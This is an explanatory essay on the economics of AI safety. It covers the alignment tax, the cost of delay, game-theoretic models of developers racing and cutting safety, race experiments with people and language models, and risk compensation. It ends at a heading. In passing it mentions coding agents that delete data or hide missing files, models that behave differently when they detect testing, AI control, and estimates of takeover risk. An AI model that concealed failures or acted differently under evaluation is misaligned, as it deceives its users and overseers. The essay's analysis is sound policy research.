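The alignment tax can be negative. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, which makes it hard to use. Training it to follow instructions makes it both better aligned and easier to sell. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Leike thought most customers would still prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI used far more computing power to generate the original model's answers.

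The same reasoning applies to agents. Businesses don't want a coding agent that deletes their data or hides the fact that a file is missing, so fixing those faults also improves the product. Developers don't need outside pressure to fix faults that their customers notice and dislike.

Other safety work brings customers no benefit that they notice. A refusal protects the people a user might have harmed but gives the user nothing. Extra testing for a one-in-a-million failure protects customers, but almost none of them notice it. Leike himself warned that the figures on customers' preferences left out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own. The case for a negative tax is therefore strong for everyday reliability but much weaker for rare disasters and harm to outsiders.

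### Why delay may be the largest tax

Better methods can lower a performance tax, and a rich company can absorb a development tax. Delays are harder to shorten with money. A developer can run thousands of tests at once, but it cannot test a fix until someone has made it, and its rivals keep improving in the meantime.

One measure of how fast AI models improve is the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

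Suppose two developers have equal horizons, and one of them waits six weeks, the minimum delay that Anthropic announced for its next model in November 2026. In that time the rival's horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*), where *t* is the wait and *d* is the doubling time. Six weeks is 1.38 months, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months the factor is 2^(1.38/3.6), or about 1.30, and the rival's horizon ends up about 30% longer.

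| Wait | Rival's lead | Rival's horizon if the waiting developer stays at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 29 hours |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 35 hours |
| 3 months | 78% | 48 hours |
| 9 months | 466% | 153 hours |

At this pace, the nine months that OpenAI once spent aligning GPT-3 would leave a rival with a horizon almost six times as long.

The calculation assumes that the rival does not also wait and that the developer makes no progress during the delay. The developer can usually continue some research, which would shrink the gap. The calculation also treats progress as smooth, though it comes in jumps as new models are released, and applies the trend of the whole field to a single company.

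The doubling time is fairly certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would put the six-week lead between 27% and 34%. The horizons are much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects both developers equally does not change the lead.

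The value of a 30% lead is harder to estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so a longer horizon meant little in that range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, and the best models' horizons passed that point some time ago. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models do at work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, it finds that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work. That internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. If Naam is right, the gap that customers notice would be well below 30%.

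The gap looks small on another measure, an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. Epoch AI's 90% range for a single model, OpenAI's o1, is 2.8 points wide, so it would be hard to tell the two developers apart by their index scores.

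However, a delay puts a developer further behind its rivals if AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. If the current doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a developer that waited six weeks would let a rival get 70% ahead.

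So delay is probably the largest cost of safety work for a developer with a close rival, although the amount of lost sales is unknown. It is also the cost that a remedy applying to both developers reduces most directly. If both wait six weeks, neither gains on the other, and each loses only six weeks of sales from the better model.

### Buying the most safety for the cost

Developers also have to decide which safety measures to adopt. Buck Shlegeris describes one way to think about this in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In his model, a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and it spends this "safety budget" on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

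Suppose a developer will accept a slowdown of up to 10%, and that the effects of different measures add up. Measure A slows it by 2% and cuts the chance of a disaster by 3 percentage points. Measure B slows it by 8% for 4 points, and measure C by 10% for 2 points. The developer adopts A and B and cuts the risk by 7 points. Christiano's two responses both apply here. Researchers can find ways to make the measures slow development less, and anyone with influence over the company can persuade it to accept a larger slowdown.

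According to Shlegeris, the model fits a developer that shares the values and beliefs of people who want more safety but has to hurry, for example because it fears what a less careful competitor would do. It is less clear that outsiders should push such a developer to spend more, since by their standards it already spends about the right amount. The model also fits a developer that cares less about safety but bargains with people who care more. For instance, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company adopts certain measures. They will ask for the measures they think reduce risk most for the cost, and because they work there, they can see whether the company keeps its word.

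When pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, the developer instead tries to satisfy them. A regulator must choose measures in advance, prefers ones that outsiders can verify, and faces lobbying over the details. In the example, it might require measure C because C is the easiest to inspect. The developer would spend its whole budget but cut the risk by only 2 points instead of 7.

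In the experiments on reasoning models, those trained with DirectRefusal answered the smallest share of harmful questions, 0.8%. An agency that ranked models only by this measure would give developers a reason to adopt that training, even though it halves a model's reasoning score and there is no evidence that it prevents accidents.

In principle, a regulator could avoid this by capping the total risk and letting each company find the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Shlegeris doubts this will happen. He expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year, which no government would knowingly permit. He would therefore suspect that any official assessment putting the risk under the cap was wrong.

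This argument concerns how to put pressure on developers and is a weak reason not to do so. Measure C makes a developer safer if it would otherwise adopt no safety measures, and Shlegeris expects much of the reduction in risk to come from groups that do not share his views. He recommends asking for measures that are politically achievable and still work when a company adopts them half-heartedly. That is one reason he favours AI control, meaning safeguards that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Outsiders can check such safeguards more reliably than they can check whether a model is aligned.

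## Why competing developers may cut safety

A six-week delay hurts a developer much more if a close rival does not wait too. A developer therefore decides how much safety work to do partly by what it expects its rivals to do, and they do the same. Economists use game theory to study such situations and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

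### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

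A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has an ability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, enmity is 0.6, and both teams know all this. If both took every precaution, A would win safely, which is worth 1 to A and 0.4 to B. But B could then cut its safety to just under 0.7, overtake A and expect a payoff of almost 0.7. A would have to cut its own safety to stay ahead, B could cut further, and so on.

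The cutting stops when A's safety reaches 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.3. To beat that, B would have to reduce its safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth more, at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. B therefore stays just behind, and A wins with a 50% chance of disaster. Each team would have done twice as well if both had taken every precaution.

In general, if A leads B in ability by Δ and A's safety level is *s*, overtaking A is worth about *s* − Δ to B. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A's safety level is the one that makes these equal, *s* = Δ/*e*. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, A can take every precaution and still win, so it has no reason to cut safety.

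Enmity depends partly on how much a team loses if a rival wins, and developers could reduce that loss by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a promise by every team to donate part of an enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the winner must donate half, and the teams consider such a donation 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, enmity in the example would in effect fall from 0.6 to 0.33, and the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%.

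### Rivals, hostility, skill and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. The number μ measures the weight of skill. When it is high, differences in ability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
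|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Weight of skill doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. Suppose nobody knows any team's ability. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens only one time in *n* with *n* teams, or a fifth of the time with five. The gain and loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), which falls as teams are added.

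As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability. The weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a skill weight of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

In this model, an accident is never more likely when teams know nobody's ability than when they know their own or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Knowing only their own ability can be more or less dangerous than knowing everyone's, depending on the other conditions, as the last two rows of the table show.

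The model assumes that a team without rivals would take every precaution and face no risk, so all the danger in the model comes from rivalry. A real developer without rivals would still face the limits of testing. The model therefore cannot show what share of real accident risk comes from competition.

### Gan's condition for racing

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate two reasons why rival companies might develop AI faster than they would if they decided together. First, a company that causes a catastrophe destroys its rivals' businesses as well as its own, but it ignores this cost to others (an externality) when it chooses its speed. Second, developing faster improves a company's chance of becoming the market leader.

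Gan's scenario covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A larger share shortens the period but leaves less time for safety research to make each new level of capability less dangerous.

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
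|---|---|---|
| *V* | Danger avoided by one more month of delay | Depends on the research share |
| *N* | Number of companies | 3 |
| *r* | Monthly discount rate, the fraction of value a company loses by waiting a month for its reward | 0.25% |
| κ | Contest sensitivity; a month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by exp(κ), about 1.08 | 0.075 |
| π | The leader's prize as a share of everything the companies have at stake | 0.5 |

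Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard (*H*), the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). If *V* is 1%, one more month of delay lowers *H* by 0.01.

Now suppose one company finishes a month earlier while the others stay as they are. Its AI accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's danger, so *H* rises by *V*/*N*. In return, the company gains *r* by getting its reward sooner and becomes more likely to win the prize.

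Let Π be the prize and *B* what each company has whether or not it wins, so that π = Π/(Π + *NB*). Evenly matched companies each win with probability 1/*N*, so each has an expected reward of Π/*N* + *B*. A month's head start raises a company's probability of winning by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², which adds Πκ(*N* − 1)/*N*² to its expected reward, a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

The company stops speeding up when the added danger cancels out the two gains:

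*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives the condition for racing companies:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

If all the companies finish a month earlier under a common rule, the industry's danger rises by the full *V*, no company's chance of winning changes, and the only gain is *r*. The best common speed is therefore the one at which *V* = *r*.

With Gan's values, the racing condition comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. A racing company will accept another month of delay only if the delay avoids 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they acted together. The externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the 8-point difference, and the contest accounts for the other 7.5.

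### What the scenario can and cannot show

These small monthly differences add up to very different outcomes.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

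A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives three times as much weight to every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

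None of these numbers was measured at a real company. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50% research share. He then chose the value of κ that would make companies race at that speed, so the 8.3% is not evidence that companies care this much about winning. The calculation does show that if companies raced this hard in a world this dangerous, impatience and the externality alone could not explain it.

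The contest matters less if the danger is lower. When Gan set the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the racing figure fell from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and the contest's average share of the gap fell from 65% to 44%. If that probability were below about 12%, impatience and the externality would push companies past the assumed speed even without a prize. The argument that competition for the market is to blame, rather than indifference to other companies' losses, therefore depends on a disputed estimate of the danger.

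### More companies, less safety

In Gan's scenario, as the number of companies rises from two to three to four, the racing figure rises from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6% a month, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Gan assumes here that an extra company adds danger only if some company speeds up. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five companies.

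*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In this model, when more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom if it arrives.

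They also find a critical market size above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because a company that holds back is still exposed to what its rivals build. Below that size, companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. Mergers can therefore make people better off, which conflicts with governments' usual aim of keeping markets competitive.

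The three models give the same result about the number of rivals, but that result depends heavily on two shared assumptions, that the fastest developer wins and that safety work slows development. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it seems.

### When racing does not follow

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to develop AI is against a country's or company's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, its benefits may be smaller than people think, and it makes opponents more likely to race too. The paper therefore disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

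A shared risk of disaster can give companies a reason not to race. Suppose two companies split a market worth 100, and a company that races alone takes all of it. If racing is harmless, each company should race whatever the other does. Now suppose that any racing brings a 60% chance of a disaster that ruins both. Racing alone is then worth 40 on average, less than the 50 each company gets if both hold back. But if one company expects the other to race, it should race too, because a 40% chance of half the market is better than nothing. Each company should therefore hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

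Readers of the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can use sliders to enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom. In the example above, the game changes when that probability passes 50%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this in more detail, using a model of two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's AI improves. "Racing" means always going at top speed, and "pacing" means slowing down so that safety knowledge can keep up.

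The number λ summarises the danger of racing. It is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value it actually has.

| Danger of racing | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

Here 1 − *g* is the speed that companies give up by pacing. If both advance together, their profits grow by α − β for each unit of progress, so below the lower limit, racing is more profitable than pacing, even allowing for disaster. Above the upper limit, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both paced, but each should race if it expects the other always to race.

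Even when the danger is very high, the leading developer keeps racing if safety has already fallen far enough behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Faster safety research changes these incentives by lowering both limits, so companies will hold back at levels of danger where they would otherwise have raced. But when danger rises steadily with the distance from safety, companies may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can. Better measurement of the danger could also help. The companies in the model know how dangerous racing is, but real executives may underestimate the danger and race when accurate information would have stopped them.

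Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. Between the two limits, pacing may therefore last only if the rival notices soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help rivals notice sooner.

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information need not conflict with this, because the two papers concern different kinds of knowledge. A team that knows a rival's ability before making a single, final choice can work out how much safety it has to give up. If a company can see what a rival does over time, it can hold back on condition that the rival does too. Developers make many choices over many months, so the case for openness is probably more relevant to them.

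Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume instead that a company that stops can never restart, and that danger comes only from building more advanced AI. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though possibly later than a monopolist would. If they find out very slowly, it can be rational for neither company ever to stop, and then disaster is certain. In one version, a company suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops, and if that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

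Faster detection can even do harm at first in that version. If each company can quickly find out whether the other has stopped, both may prefer to wait for the other to stop.

The paper opens with an example of the problem from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, but they fit a problem of trust better than a prisoner's dilemma.

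### People who played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online raced in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival.

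The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

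Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. (The researchers added the 10% group later.) Players' results on a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The rules of the game may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player who did the same would tie and earn 59 points. A single Unsafe choice would win the race by half a step and raise the player's expected score in every group. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice would carry only a 10% chance of a setback, and the expected score would be about 99.

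The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result only just reached statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

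These findings were exploratory, and the researchers caution that they show associations, not causes. The experiment also did not measure how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. Comparing them with people who developed the same technology alone would test that directly. The participants were members of the public competing for points. They had no colleagues, customers or regulators to answer to, and their carelessness could hurt only themselves.

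### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model mostly kept to a narrow style of play, while people varied widely.

These choices probably don't reflect strategy. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may have understood more, but their choices also depended heavily on wording. In the five that the researchers tested for this, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious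 to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Races with more players did not clearly support the prediction that extra rivals increase risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra rivals.

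### One winner, slower safety, shared disaster

There is little direct evidence of how developers behave, so the case that competition makes them less careful depends largely on how well the theoretical models' assumptions fit the industry.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins the race. In Gan's model, a lead is less decisive. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. If arriving first were half as decisive, Gan's racing companies would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Business customers can easily switch models, so a developer that falls behind loses them quickly, but a leader cannot count on keeping them either. A short lead may therefore be worth less than a race with one winner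 implies.

The models also assume that safety slows a developer down. Long testing and waiting for a fix do, but the assumption is much less true of everyday reliability, where the alignment tax can be negative and competition rewards safety. The theory better explains why developers neglect rare failures and make decisions such as Uber's to drop the second operator.

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ruins every competitor, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. That assumption fits ordinary accidents least well. When a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, her death set Uber back but did not ruin its rivals.

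Other researchers have modelled a risk that falls on the careless company alone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a company that ignores precautions develops faster but may suffer a setback that its rivals escape. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that the public learns of the carelessness and stops buying the product. If these losses are large and likely enough, a company has reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

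Neither kind of model includes harm to people like Herzberg, who neither own the companies nor buy their products. Gan's common rule is the one that would be best for the companies, so even if they all agreed to it, they might accept more danger than the public would. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies care only about their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies bore some of society's losses.

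## What happens to accident risk when safety becomes cheaper

Researchers have found ways to make AI models safer with less loss of performance. A developer can use these methods to release the same product with less danger, or to build a more capable product that is about as dangerous as before. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. The standard example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt.

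### The safety-performance tradeoff

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, a company can reach a certain maximum performance at each level of safety, and it has to accept more danger to go higher. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. If companies kept their performance the same, they would get the full gain in safety. But raising performance now means giving up less safety, so competing companies use part of the gain to perform better.

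In a simplified example, two equally skilled companies compete for a prize, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 40% plus one percentage point for each unit of performance. A company gets nothing if it loses or if its own AI causes a disaster.

Each company then chooses 20 units. It has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so it gets the prize 20% of the time. If only one company went up to 30 units, it would have a 60% chance of winning but only a 30% chance of then avoiding disaster, so its chance of getting the prize would fall to 18%.

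| Change | Risk of disaster if performance stays at 20 | Performance each company chooses | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20 | 60% |
| Fixed part of the risk falls from 40% to 10% | 30% | 30 | 40% |
| Same change, but nobody can build more than 20 units | 30% | 20 | 30% |
| Risk per unit falls from 1 point to 0.5 | 50% | 40 | 60% |

When the fixed part of the risk falls by 30 points and nothing limits performance, the companies add 10 points back by building more powerful AI. Neither gains from this, because both do it and their chances of winning stay equal. Each gets the prize 30% of the time, but each would have got it 35% of the time if both had stayed at 20 units of performance.

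Write *a* for the fixed part of the risk, *k* for the risk per unit, *p* for the company's own performance and *q* for its rival's. The company maximises

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *a* − *kp*)

If the rivals are equal, this leads both to raise *p* until *kp* = (1 − *a*)/3, so the total risk is (1 + 2*a*)/3. Lowering *a* by three percentage points therefore lowers the total by two. Lowering *k* does not change the total, because the companies raise performance by exactly enough to offset it.

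### The performance boundary

The companies in the third row of the table cannot use a safety gain to build anything more powerful, so the whole gain reduces risk. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, calls this limit a performance boundary. Beyond it, more performance is prohibitively expensive.

Companies below the boundary may gain no safety from small improvements. In one of the app's scenarios, total safety stays the same until safety is cheap enough for the companies to reach the boundary, and then it starts to rise. The same happens in the example if the boundary is at 40 units. Halving the risk per unit leaves the total risk at 60%, but halving it again lowers the total to 50%.

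Modeling Cooperation points out that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because careless companies already build the most powerful AI they can. More cautious companies hold back, so they have room to speed up when safety methods improve. Anthropic was holding back in this way when it delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Better safety methods might have made that model safer or just shortened the delay.

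The boundary also moves. Frontier models improve within months, so a company that cannot use a safety gain today may be able to use it next year. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model leaves out the possibility that safer methods encourage researchers to push the boundary outwards. It expects some risk compensation in that case, but less than when companies start far below the boundary.

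In the model, a safety breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The realistic worry is therefore that companies will offset much of the safety gain, and it would be a mistake to cite the model as evidence that safety research does harm.

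The app includes three other cases in which safety research reduces risk. An improvement that does not scale with performance reduces risk, much like the cut in fixed risk in the example. An improvement that only the leading company receives can also reduce it. If the leader is already at its boundary, helping the company behind it can reduce risk too.

Cheaper safety can also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a model only if it estimates the risk of disaster at below 5%, and a new method cuts that estimate from 8% to 4%. The model is safer, but the company now releases it, so the public faces a 4% risk from it instead of none. The release may still be worthwhile if the model is very useful or replaces a more dangerous one.

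### When computing power becomes cheaper

Safety work also becomes cheaper when computing power does, but so does performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between the two:

*p* = *B* *X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A* *X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power a company uses for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive it is at each. *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

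If the companies are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when θ is above it. Jensen and colleagues checked this by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove it in general.

For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose that a company with 4-to-1 odds buys four times as much computing power for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety spending alone would double its odds to 8 to 1, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. The odds therefore improve to about 5.7 to 1 (85%) if θ is 0.5, but worsen to about 2.8 to 1 (74%) if θ is 1.5.

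Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it could be low, or even negative, where only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars. They also cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that training language models to be harmless scaled with model size about as well as training them to be helpful. But preventing rare disasters in systems that can tell when they are being tested could easily scale worse.

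Accident risk also depends on who gets the cheaper computing power. A very large subsidy to one company can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk by making the race closer. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize has a fixed size, so a company with a secure lead gains nothing by improving performance further. In practice, better models attract more customers, which gives even a secure leader a reason to keep improving performance.

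In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### How much of the gain a race uses up

Gan calculated the size of this effect in his scenario, where three companies race each other and each initially spends 5% of its computing power on safety research.

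He then changed the amount of safety research, or its yield, meaning how much a month of it teaches the company.

| Change | Probability of catastrophe if speed stays constant | Probability when companies race | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| Safety share raised from 5% to 25% | about 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |
| Yield 25% higher | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| Yield 50% higher | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
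| Yield doubled | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

The 46% is calculated from Gan's equations, and the other figures are his own. Racing offsets about a quarter of the gain from the larger safety share and 26% to 34% of the gain from a higher yield.

A racing company waits another month only if the delay removes enough danger to make up for falling behind. When safety research becomes more productive, an extra month removes less danger because less remains, so waiting is less worthwhile. If safety research yields 25% more, the companies raise the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%. Companies under a common rule also raise their share, but only from 0.06% to 0.22%, so rivalry is not the only cause of risk compensation.

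Less productive safety research does not slow the companies down either. When Gan cut the yield of safety research by a quarter, the companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research, because they learned too little by waiting to justify the delay. The probability of catastrophe rose to 89%.

In this model, technical work helps a great deal, but companies lose part of the gain by racing, and most of the danger usually remains. Doubling the yield of technical work still leaves a 44% chance of catastrophe. Slowing the race reduces the risk much more, but only if companies are willing to wait for years. A common rule that could add at most 12 months would still leave a 47% chance, slightly worse than racing with doubled yield.

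The calculation for the larger safety share probably overstates how far real companies would speed up. The companies in the model put all of the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. They lose nothing by doing this because Gan does not count income from customers, which real companies need to pay their bills. Like the rest of his scenario, the results also depend on assumed values, including how quickly safety research reduces danger.

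### A direct test with people

The online race game described earlier also tests risk compensation, because Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum risk of a setback between groups but kept the rewards the same.

The researchers worked out what rational players would do if they had only four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy. With a maximum risk of 90%, both players would start with Safe and copy each other, so neither would ever take a risk. With a maximum of 60%, both would choose Unsafe in every round. Cutting the maximum risk by a third would therefore raise each player's chance of a setback from zero to 60%, a far worse result than if riskier behaviour had only cancelled out the safety gain.

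Contrary to the theory, real players chose Unsafe about equally often in the two groups, so they would have kept most or all of the benefit of the lower danger. The 10% group chose it somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. Players may have paid little attention to the probabilities. Companies with analysts and years of experience might respond more as the theory predicts.

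### What happened when cars became safer

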